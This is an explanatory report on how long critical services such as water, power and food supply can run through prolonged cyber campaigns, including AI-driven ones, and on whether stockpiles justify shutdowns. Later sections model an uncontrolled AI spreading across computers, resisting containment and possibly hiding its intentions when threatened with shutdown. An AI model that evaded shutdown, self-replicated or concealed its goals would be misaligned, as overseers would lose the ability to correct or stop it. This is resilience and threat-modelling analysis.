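In the endurance formula, a stock stops shrinking once deliveries match use. A service can run indefinitely when this is true of everything it needs. A waterworks on a river rarely runs out of water to treat, so how long it can run usually depends on power, chemicals, people and spare parts.

Suppose a water works has four days of diesel and 30 days of treatment chemicals. It normally receives 20 days' worth of chemicals at a time. In an emergency it cuts output to 40 per cent of normal, the minimum service the town has set.

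| Input | Lasts at full output | Lasts at 40% output | What would keep it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 4 days | 8 days | Solar panels and batteries for 60% of the power, and a fuel delivery every 2 weeks |
| Chemicals | 30 days | 75 days | One normal load every 50 days |
| 12 trained operators | Weeks, at 56 hours each a week | Months, at 42 hours each a week | More trained people |

Fuel use falls only by half because some equipment has to run regardless of output. With solar panels and batteries supplying an average of 60 per cent of the power still needed, the full tank lasts 20 days. A tanker that comes every two weeks then arrives with six days of fuel left. The chemicals need even fewer deliveries, although treating dirty river water after a storm would use them up faster.

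The staffing figures assume that running everything by hand takes four people on duty around the clock, or 672 hours a week. Reduced output cuts this to three people, partly because crews don't have to visit the water towers so often. A tower that holds 12 hours of normal use lasts 30 hours at 40 per cent of that use, so a crew can fill it once a day. But if two of the 12 operators fall ill, the other ten each have to work just over 50 hours a week.

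After that, spare parts may limit how long the works can keep running. Suppose it keeps two spares for six pumps that each break down about once a year. If breakdowns are random, the chance of needing a third spare is about 19 per cent over three months and 58 per cent over six. Running the pumps without their automatic protection would probably make breakdowns more common.

The works no longer has to shut down after four or eight days, but it now depends on two kinds of lorry and a stock of spare pumps. An attacker might still reach the chemical supplier's ordering system. With a standing order on paper, the supplier would know what to send and when without receiving a message. If chemicals ran out altogether, the works could still pump untreated water for toilets, washing and firefighting, and tell people to boil what they drink, which they would need gas or electricity at home to do.

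### CI Fortify in Australia, the United States and elsewhere

CI Fortify, which ASD launched in October 2025, is the clearest official attempt to plan for operating without outside networks. Under it, operators should be able to keep critical services running through three months of isolation and completely rebuild their vital systems. Critical services are those that Australians need to survive, or that support national security and the economy.

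Operators need to be able to rebuild their systems because isolation can fail. The attacker may have acted before staff cut the connections, or left something behind that takes effect later. Staff may also be unsure that they have removed the intruder, or find that they can't trust their usual backups. ASD therefore wants operators to keep tested copies of software and settings offline, and to store spare equipment where crews can reach it quickly.

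In the United States, CISA announced its own version on 5 May 2026. CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation* reports that the agency is asking for plans that allow safe operation in isolation for "weeks to months". CISA tells operators to assume that outside connections will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access to their operational technology. Acting director Nick Andersen named AI as a primary concern behind the initiative because it is speeding up attacks, according to The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*.

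On 28 July 2026, the day after the Minnesota attack ended, ASD published detailed advice with its American, British and Canadian counterparts. It consists of six steps:

1. Identify the systems and networks that the critical service can't do without.
2. Identify the customers who depend on it most, such as military sites and other vital services, and set a target for what they will receive.
3. Group systems by how vital and how exposed they are.
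4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access.
5. Build separate networks and points where staff can cut the connections.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The second step is to express minimum service as a number, such as megawatts or gallons a day. This works better for electricity than for water. Andersen pointed out that energy companies can choose which customers to supply first, while water systems generally aren't built to prioritise particular customers except during recovery. A hospital on a water main gets water when the streets around it do, so the utility may have to supply the whole district or send tankers.

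ASD illustrates the sixth step with an imaginary electricity transmission company that isolates itself in five stages. It first blocks remote workers from reaching the control systems, then blocks remote access from computers on its own premises. Next it cuts the links to its office network, and then the less important links to other power companies. Finally, it disconnects its control systems completely. The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage, so nobody has to argue about it during an attack.

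An operator should periodically test isolating all its vital systems at the same time. If it isolates them one at a time, a system may keep working only because it relies on another that is still connected. Staff also need a paper copy of the isolation plan, since the computer that holds the electronic copy may be unavailable.

None of this is compulsory. ASD isn't a regulator, and the law firm Crowell & Moring says the US version isn't binding either. But the firm expects that after an incident, regulators, insurers and courts will ask whether a company had followed it (*CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026).

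### Where the three months come from

ASD justifies isolation by pointing out that attackers can target an operator persistently, but it doesn't base the three-month figure on how long attackers persist. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infra*, Heidi Hutchison, a senior ASD official, said ASD chose three months to make managers plan properly, because a company might cope without its billing system for a week or two but would struggle without it for three months. She added that three months would give a company time to work out a more lasting solution if the crisis went on for six months.

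The three-month target is less about stockpiling than it seems. A company could meet it by storing three months of supplies, but these would run out after 90 days. A company that had found ways to do its essential work without outside networks would have much less reason to stop at that point.

The billing example also shows that money can limit how long a service runs, which engineers may overlook. ASD warns that isolation will break business processes, and that staff will probably have to do by hand any automated task that depends on a link between the isolated network and outside ones. Some of those tasks bring in revenue. A water company that sends no bills for three months goes without about a quarter of its annual income, at least for a time, while still paying for diesel, chemicals and overtime.

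### How ready operators are

In December 2024 the research organisation MITRE gathered more than 200 people from 70 organisations, including utilities and government agencies, for a classified exercise about a long cyber conflict. One participant concluded, "We were prepared for a cyber attack, not a cyber war." According to MITRE's *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* (2025), many emergency plans covered isolated events but not long outages or shortages, and agreements to help neighbours might fail if everyone needed help at once.

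The exercise was a tabletop discussion, and nobody had to run a plant by hand. MITRE's public summary doesn't give the number of operators who could have kept operating. CISA has started assessing individual operators, but Andersen wouldn't tell reporters how many or where.

ASD expects that some operators will struggle at first to isolate themselves completely, depending on their networks, business processes and staffing. According to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* (2026), electricity companies that control equipment through the cloud, or let suppliers manage it, probably have much work left to do.

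The Minnesota case is more encouraging, because the utilities there are mostly small and kept water running during a real attack. But water is easier to run by hand than electricity. If a pump starts an hour late, the water tower makes up the difference. A power grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, so a crew with a radio and a clipboard could not balance a regional grid the way it can run a town's water.

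### Tired crews and missing suppliers

The staff needed for manual work may not be available. Many small water utilities rely on remote control because it lets one employee watch distant pumps and tanks without visiting them. MITRE warns that fewer people may come to work as an emergency goes on, for personal or contractual reasons. An engineer whose children have no heating or food, for example, may reasonably stay at home. MITRE recommends long-term support for critical staff and their families.

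Manual skills can also be lost. Operators who have always used a screen may never have opened a particular valve by hand, and those who did may have retired. CISA asks companies to practise switching to manual work in drills, as well as discussing it. An afternoon drill would show whether operators can find the valve, but not whether they would still make good decisions in their seventh straight 56-hour week.

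Crews in the field also have to tell each other what they see. MITRE found that organisations often overestimated their backup communications, and that voice calls, the usual fallback, might not last through a long outage. iTnews reports that a nationwide outage at Telstra, Australia's largest phone company, interrupted emergency calls, card payments and Victoria's regional trains on 8 July 2026. A water company whose crews coordinated by mobile phone would have had trouble running its pumps by hand that day, even if every pump worked.

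Suppliers are another weak point, because many utilities depend on them to diagnose and repair control equipment. ASD advises operators to remove outside dependencies where they can and to check that their contracts include priority support, though a supplier may have promised the same to many other customers. Some software also won't run until it has checked its licence with a server on the internet, so a company with clean copies and trained staff could still be unable to restart.

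### Intruders who are already inside

Isolation works best if staff cut the connections before the attacker gets in, but CISA assumes that the attacker may already be inside. Matthew Hartman, a cyber-security expert, told The Record that state hackers such as Volt Typhoon had embedded themselves so deeply that nobody could count on removing them soon. He thinks defenders should still try to remove them and also limit the damage an intruder can do.

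Cutting the connections would at least stop a remote attacker from sending new instructions. It might also limit an AI attacker's ability to adapt, because the controllers in a pumping station don't have the computing power to run a capable model. The attacker would have only the small programs it had already installed, which couldn't adjust much to what the crew did next. This is a reasonable inference about today's equipment, but nobody has tested it in a real campaign.

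Isolation protects systems less the longer it lasts, because they miss security updates and outside specialists can't see what is happening on them. Staff have to carry files in on memory sticks, which can bring in malware, and the machines that check the sticks may be out of date too. If AI tools keep finding new flaws quickly, a plant that reconnects after three months could have many known weaknesses. ASD tells operators to account for these risks during isolation and when they reconnect.

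Some services can't isolate themselves completely. A company with hundreds of remote sites may have to send its control signals over a phone company's network, and others can't provide their service without the internet. ASD advises them to encrypt the signals, strengthen the boundary around their control systems and be ready to rebuild quickly. How long they last then depends more on how many times they can rebuild than on keeping every attacker out.

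### Power islands

In the water-works example, diesel ran out first, and local power is the main way to remove that limit. *Surfing the Wave* (Stockton, 2025), a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, proposes dividing parts of the American grid into "power islands" that can disconnect from the main grid in a blackout, supply the customers inside them and reconnect later. A power island is usually a microgrid, a group of generators and users with clear boundaries that operators can control as one unit.

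Paul Stockton notes that many hospitals and emergency centres store enough diesel for at least a few days. Adding solar panels and long-duration batteries might let them run for much longer. He also expects power islands to make the grid harder to attack. The United States already has more than five million solar installations, so an attacker trying to black out a whole region would face far more targets than when a few large power stations supplied nearly all the power.

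San Diego's power company operates 20 microgrids with a total capacity of 95 megawatts, and has more than 200 megawatts in development. The company's peak demand is close to 5,000 megawatts, so the existing microgrids could meet only about 2 per cent of it. Using that power for water pumps and hospitals could still save many lives.

It is much harder to build an island large enough for a port. The Port of Los Angeles covers 7,500 acres and has 1,932 pieces of cargo-handling equipment, and Stockton doubts that it has room for enough solar panels and other generators. The neighbouring Port of Long Beach has a smaller project to protect its security command centre with 300 kilowatts of solar panels and a 250-kilowatt battery. In southern California, panels of that size produce about 60 kilowatts averaged over day and night, which may be enough for a control room but not for the cranes.

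In northern Europe, solar panels produce only a small fraction of their June output in December, so an island that could run indefinitely in summer might depend on diesel again by winter.

Stockton acknowledges that if many solar and battery systems share a flaw, an attacker could stop them in several regions at once, and that most US states have no compulsory cyber-security rules for them. The US armed forces are building hundreds of microgrids, but he found no requirement in the plans to secure the equipment that controls them. If thousands of islands disconnected from the grid at the same moment, the sudden change could also disturb the rest of the grid and help cause the blackout they were meant to survive.

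Like scattered stores, islands help most when they use varied equipment, and people also have to be able to run them without an outside connection.

### Growing food without electricity

Power islands would keep a few essential sites running. Some researchers have studied a far worse case, in which most of the world loses electricity for a year or more and farmers run out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. No cyber attack on record has come close to causing this, but the case gives an idea of what minimum service would mean for food.

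*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model of how harvests depend on these supplies. In the model, yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, depending on the crop, with existing stocks rationed. Once the stocks are gone, yields fall by 35 to 48 per cent. The losses are largest where farming is most industrial, reaching about 75 per cent in some areas, while most African countries lose less.

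*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models international trade in the same four crops, which provide about 60 per cent of the world's calories. In the model, most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their imports of these crops. The model includes only the effect of smaller harvests, so closed ports and failed payment systems would make the loss worse.

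If a country grew half of its grain and imported the other half, and both fell by 40 per cent, a six-month grain store like Finland's would last 15 months at the normal rate of use. That is long enough to reach the next harvest, but not to make up for another poor one after that. In normal years, about a third of the world's cereals feeds animals, so a country could close much of the gap by slaughtering many of its animals early, but it would have to decide to do so while it still had grain in store.

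A cyber campaign would leave farms intact, so unless the power stayed off for a growing season, the more immediate danger would be that food didn't reach the shops. Wholesalers, like water works, could prepare for this. If their ordering systems failed, they could use a printed list of addresses to send each shop a standard load of basic foods on agreed days. Some shops would get too much and others too little, and there would be hardly any fresh fruit, but drivers could keep delivering as long as they had fuel and the mills had power.

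## Does the time bought change the outcome?

Rationing, hand-run pumps and standing orders on paper can stretch a buffer a long way. A sceptic can accept all that and still argue that buffers only delay a shortage:

1. Every store is finite.
2. A campaign can outlast any store, or return once it is empty.
3. Responders will not end the campaign before then.
4. So the store only postpones the shortage.

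The argument holds only if the campaign outlasts the store, but the second step shows only that it can. How likely it is to do so depends on who is attacking.

### Which attackers make the argument true

Stocks of food and diesel are finite, but a water works that crews run by hand isn't limited to what it has in store. The argument therefore applies there only if the attacker can also stop its lorries and staff.

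Many human attackers do not want to outlast an emergency buffer. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of Congress played the US government during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, and won a target by having three more tokens there than the other side.

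The agent first disrupted West Coast ports, for about three to five days. Its aim was to delay American forces while China moved against Taiwan, so a port that could load ships by hand for a week would have prevented most of that delay. Against such an attacker, a buffer only has to last as long as the disruption is useful to the attacker.

When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, the agent attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT firms that connect shippers with carriers. It then attacked undefended AI tools for forecasting demand and routing cargo. The durations come from a token game and are weak evidence about real ports, but the agent's repeated moves to the least protected targets seem realistic.

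Whether responders could end a campaign by an uncontrolled AI depends mostly on how far the AI has spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutting down an AI relatively straightforward if it runs only in data centres, but doubts that anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the term "bounded" loss of control for cases that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. Buffers probably matter most in these cases, because responders can succeed but need time.

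Switching off the AI may also leave the harm in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping one component from stopping the process it belongs to, since other systems and people may already have acted on its output. If an AI has sent a fuel wholesaler's lorries to the wrong towns, switching it off doesn't bring them back.

| Attacker | Would it outlast 30 days of stores, or return? | Could responders end the campaign in 30 days? | Do buffers only delay? |
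|---|---|---|---|
| Gang seeking a ransom | Rarely | Often | Usually not |
| State seeking a few days' advantage | It may return, but gains most early on | Perhaps, by negotiation or retaliation | Usually not |
| State at war | Yes | Unlikely | Yes, unless minimum service can continue |
| Uncontrolled AI in a few known data centres | Only if nobody acts | Probably | Probably not |
| Uncontrolled AI on computers around the world | Possibly | Perhaps not at all | Quite possibly |

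These entries are judgements, and nobody has seen a real case of either kind of uncontrolled campaign. The sceptic's case is strongest for an AI that has spread around the world, for which Vermeer found no reliable remedy. A state at war supports the sceptic less than it seems to, because Russia has attacked Ukraine's energy supply for years and Ukraine has kept a reduced service going with repairs and help from its neighbours.

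### Thirty days of supplies or a five-day plan

A country with 30 days of supplies but no response plan could run out before it restores service. A country with only seven days of supplies could avoid that if it has tested a way to restore minimum service in five days.

Suppose the stocked country could improvise a recovery in 20 days, between Maersk's 10 and Jaguar Land Rover's 38. To keep the sums simple, this example assumes that normal supply resumes as soon as minimum service does, and that each country can then add a quarter of a day's supplies to its stores each day.

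| What happens | Stocked country | Rehearsed country |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, and the response goes as expected | 10 days of supplies left | 2 days of supplies left |
| One attack, and the response takes twice as long | 10 days without supplies | 3 days without supplies |
| A second attack after ten normal days | 7.5 days without supplies | Half a day without supplies |
| Further attacks, each after ten normal days | 17.5 days without supplies in every 30 | 2.5 days without supplies in every 15 |
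| No response works | Runs out after 30 days | Runs out after 7 days |

The rehearsed country does much better if the attacker keeps returning, because it saves 15 days of supplies in every outage. It could get through the second attack by cutting use by a tenth, while the stocked country would have to cut use by more than a third.

If no response works, the stocked country has 23 more days. It might use them to devise a plan, though its officials would be working without reliable power or phones. Its larger store also gives it only slightly more room for error. It runs short if recovery takes more than 50 per cent longer than expected, compared with 40 per cent for the rehearsed country.

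Each country should probably add what it lacks. With another week of supplies, the country with a rehearsed plan could cope with a response that took twice as long as planned, or with four successive attacks instead of one. The country with 30 days of food would gain far more from a tested plan than from another day of food.

### Why stores might make leaders readier to order a shutdown

Gruetzemacher gives a different reason to build up reserves. If people can live through a shutdown of networks or power, leaders are more likely to order one against an AI that is out of control.

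He divides resilience into two kinds. One keeps containment possible however capable the AI becomes, for example through physical off switches at power stations that no software can override. The other limits the harm that containment itself does, and includes stores of food and medicine. He considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no government has acted on their work.

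Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. The mildest affect no more than a single data centre. The next class includes cutting networks or shutting down groups of data centres, and the most severe shuts down power and production across wide areas. As a rough rule, the damage that justifies a measure should be about as large as the damage the measure would do. Stores reduce the damage a measure would do, so they also reduce the damage needed to justify it.

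Suppose an uncontrolled AI would kill 100,000 people if left alone, and a network shutdown that was certain to stop it would kill 20,000 by interrupting medicine and food deliveries. Ordering the shutdown would save lives on average only if the chance that the threat is real were above 20 per cent. If stockpiles reduced the shutdown's toll to 2,000, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent. If the shutdown had only a 50 per cent chance of working, these thresholds would double to 40 and 4 per cent.

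A government that used the lower threshold and acted whenever the chance was 4 per cent would be wrong 24 times out of 25, and people might not put up with many mistaken shutdowns. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders the most severe measures, but accepts that this may be hard to reach quickly.

The RAND exercise on a rogue-AI attack gives his argument some support. Smith and colleagues report that participants in all four runs wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, and that uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards preventive action even if it was disruptive. Stores would ease their worry that a shutdown could cut people off from essentials. But the participants also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, and stores would not solve that problem. They were also playing a game, so they may have been bolder than leaders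 whose citizens would lose their water.

### Would a credible shutdown deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher argues that an AI planning to take control would be less sure of success if it knew people could survive a shutdown and were prepared to order one. In that case, the reserves would have helped even if nobody used them.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper funded by Los Alamos National Laboratory's AI office, questions whether such a system can be deterred. Deterrence requires an opponent that notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. A highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to share those incentives, and sanctions or threats of retaliation may not affect its behaviour.

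This objection is strongest against threats of punishment, but Gruetzemacher mostly describes deterrence by denial, which works by making an attack unlikely to succeed. A burglar who doesn't fear prison may still walk past a house with a good lock. To be deterred this way, the AI only needs to have goals and estimate its chances of reaching them.

Even then, deterrence might fail. Gruetzemacher notes that a system that expects people to replace it soon may take large risks, because it gains nothing by waiting. A credible threat of shutdown could also give an AI more reason to hide its intentions until it was harder to stop. Nobody has tested any of this, so deterring an uncontrolled AI is a poor reason to buy reserves, though it would be a welcome side effect. Deterrence is more plausible against states. A government that hopes to gain three days by closing its rival's ports has less reason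 to try if the ports can work without their computers.

### A shutdown draws on the same stores

People would have to live on their reserves during both the attack and the shutdown meant to end it. If the stocked country orders a shutdown after 12 days of an outage, it has 18 days of supplies left. If responders then need 24 days to find and remove the AI, the country runs out six days too early. Had it ordered the shutdown after three days, it would have finished with three days of supplies to spare. Supplies are therefore more likely to last if leaders order the shutdown early, when they know least about the attack.

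A shutdown also does more harm once the stores run out. Until then, people mainly lose money and comfort. After that, each further day leads to deaths, so the pressure to reconnect rises sharply.

Giving in to that pressure before responders had removed the AI would leave the country in the same danger as before, but with empty warehouses. A second shutdown would be far harder to order.

Choosing the least harmful measure first helps. Gruetzemacher lists five things that an AI needs to operate worldwide, roughly from least to most harmful for people to lose: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Closing a few data centres might not use up any of a household's food, while cutting the power would start to drain nearly every reserve at once.

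Responders could also restore power while keeping networks off, which Gruetzemacher suggests might maintain containment. Utilities that had prepared for months of isolation, as CI Fortify recommends, could then supply people without reconnecting. He adds that replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat had gone, but he doubts that any government would do this unless the damage was close to existential.

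His framework leaves out how countries would coordinate, which he counts among its most significant limitations. If only one country shut down its networks, it might use up its reserves while the AI kept running abroad.

### Who gains from the extra weeks

Defenders can use the time to fix flaws, bring in specialists and agree on who is in charge, but an uncontrolled AI might use it to spread to more computers or become more capable. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that even force may stop working once such a system can replicate and secure its own computing power and energy.

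Suppose an AI runs on 100 computers and doubles that number every five days, while a clean-up team can clear 200 a day. If the team starts on day five, it faces 200 computers and needs little more than a day. From about day 19, the AI adds computers faster than the team can clear them, so a team that starts later can't catch up. A country that began with a month of food would still have 11 days' worth at that point. If the team waits until the food runs out on day 30, the AI has 6,400 computers and is adding more than 900 a day.

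The numbers in this example are invented, and real growth would slow as the AI ran out of suitable machines. But the example shows that a response can have a deadline that doesn't depend on how much food is stored. Extra food can change the outcome only if responders act before that deadline, and with a comfortable reserve they may not notice how close it is.

Against human attackers, time is more likely to favour the defenders, though perhaps not at first. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026) predicts a period of severe vulnerability before AI-based defences are in full use, when attackers could move faster than defenders using older procedures can respond. The best results for these defences so far come from pilots and controlled tests. A month gained during that period is less useful to a utility that installs updates by hand every quarter than to one that can repair flaws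 within a day.

People living on stored supplies may also be able to wait longer than their government can. In the Taiwan exercise, American households could easily have managed for five days while the ports were disrupted. The US military could not wait that long, so the delay helped the attacker even though nobody went hungry.

### What delay is worth when it isn't decisive

A postponed shortage is as bad as an immediate one only if it is certain to come and equally harmful whenever it comes. The sceptic's conclusion depends on both assumptions.

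Nobody knows in advance how long a campaign will last. Suppose that each day there is a 3 per cent chance that it ends for reasons unrelated to the country's own response, such as the attacker losing interest or another government finding the culprits. With seven days of supplies, the country has a 19 per cent chance of seeing the campaign end before it runs out. With 30 days, the chance is 60 per cent, and the average time without supplies falls from 27 days to 13.

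The larger store therefore halves the expected shortage, even though nobody in the country has done anything to stop the attack. Campaigns end for many reasons, and each extra day of food is another chance for this one to end before the food runs out. If nobody can ever stop the AI, the daily chance of an end is zero and the larger store only postpones the shortage.

Even then, people can use the time. Families can leave cities that depend on pumped water, and farmers can plant crops that need less fuel. A shortage in April is easier to survive than one in January because people need less heating, so a stockpile that delays a shortage from September to December could make it worse unless people use those months to prepare for the cold.

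### Do full stores make people careless?

Stockpiles might make people complacent. A household might buy fewer emergency supplies if it thinks the government has plenty, and a minister with full warehouses might put off funding a response plan. Economists call the household's response crowding out, since public protection replaces private effort. Moral hazard is their term for taking more risks because someone else will bear the cost.

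The evidence comes mostly from natural disasters, and it is mixed. In surveys in Austria and England, people protected by public works such as dams and levees had taken fewer measures of their own, but in Romania there was no such link. The surveys also showed no sign that people prepared less because they expected compensation after a flood. Austrians had done more to protect their homes than the English or Romanians, who have less access to public help after disasters.

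Studies of insurance have found different results for different kinds of preparation. Among more than 1,000 New York homeowners surveyed after Hurricane Sandy, those with flood insurance had done more long-term work to protect their homes than those without it, but less when a flood was about to arrive. A comparison of survey data from Germany and the United States found no moral hazard, meaning that insurance did not lead people to prepare less.

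In one survey of emergency food and water, only 30 per cent of respondents stored both as recommended. The results didn't support the idea that people neglected their stores because they relied on others. Emergency food behaved like a luxury good, which people buy disproportionately more of as their income rises, so tight budgets may explain missing stores better than complacency does. In a 2020 survey of 1,211 Californians, people who were aware of one hazard were more willing to prepare for others, which suggests that preparedness can spread from one hazard to another.

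Most of these results are correlations, and none concerns cyber attacks or ministers. There seems to be no study of whether governments with large stockpiles spend less on response, so the worry that they do is plausible but untested. A government could guard against this by publishing both how many days its stockpiles would last and how long its last restoration drill took.

### Stores, faster response and the American proposals

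CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* (July 2026) opens in an imagined 2030 in which Americans can't buy food or petrol and hospitals are running down their backup power. Its author, Andrew Faulhaber, then makes five proposals:

- make it easier for government departments and the armed forces to work together
- expand the group that coordinates federal agencies in a cyber emergency
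- keep information flowing between federal and local governments and private companies
- share intelligence about threats faster, including with allies
- encourage companies to develop AI that detects and limits attacks.

None of these would put more food in shops or diesel in hospital tanks, but Faulhaber argues that they would let the United States "buy itself time" to decide how to respond. He therefore expects good coordination to provide some of the time that a stockpile would. His most concrete idea is an operations centre where officials could meet in person if digital communications failed. He also wants a lead organisation with more authority, because CISA coordinates the response but has no clear power to give orders to other departments.

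Other proposals more directly address the places where supplies run out. After the Taiwan exercise, CSIS recommended that federal contracts and grants require procedures for operating by hand and backups that attackers can't alter. It also suggested that a bill to extend local cyber-security grants to 2035 could include matching funds for ports. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund repairs at local utilities and elsewhere. The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (2026) proposes civilian cyber reserves and regional "resilience districts", starting with port cities such as Charleston, that would prepare to restore linked services after an attack.

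These proposals include no estimate of how many days they would save, so they are hard to compare with stockpiles. An operations centre in Washington might settle a dispute between departments in an hour, but it can't open a valve in a small town. A government could ask everyone who applies for funding, whether for warehouses or response teams, how many days of shortage their project would prevent and how they would prove it.

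If attacks repeat, a faster response saves supplies every time, as it does for the rehearsed country. But a response plan can fail completely if the attacker does something its designers didn't expect, while stored food remains edible regardless.

Emergency stores also help after storms and earthquakes, and good response teams help in small incidents as well as large ones. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI accidents may become normal, and that countries that limit the costs could overtake countries that adopted advanced AI first. If two countries each gain 10 billion dollars a year from AI, but the first loses 4 billion a year to accidents and the second loses only 2 billion, the second can start two years later and still catch up in year eight. On this view, some of the spending on stores and response teams could pay for itself even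 without a lasting campaign.
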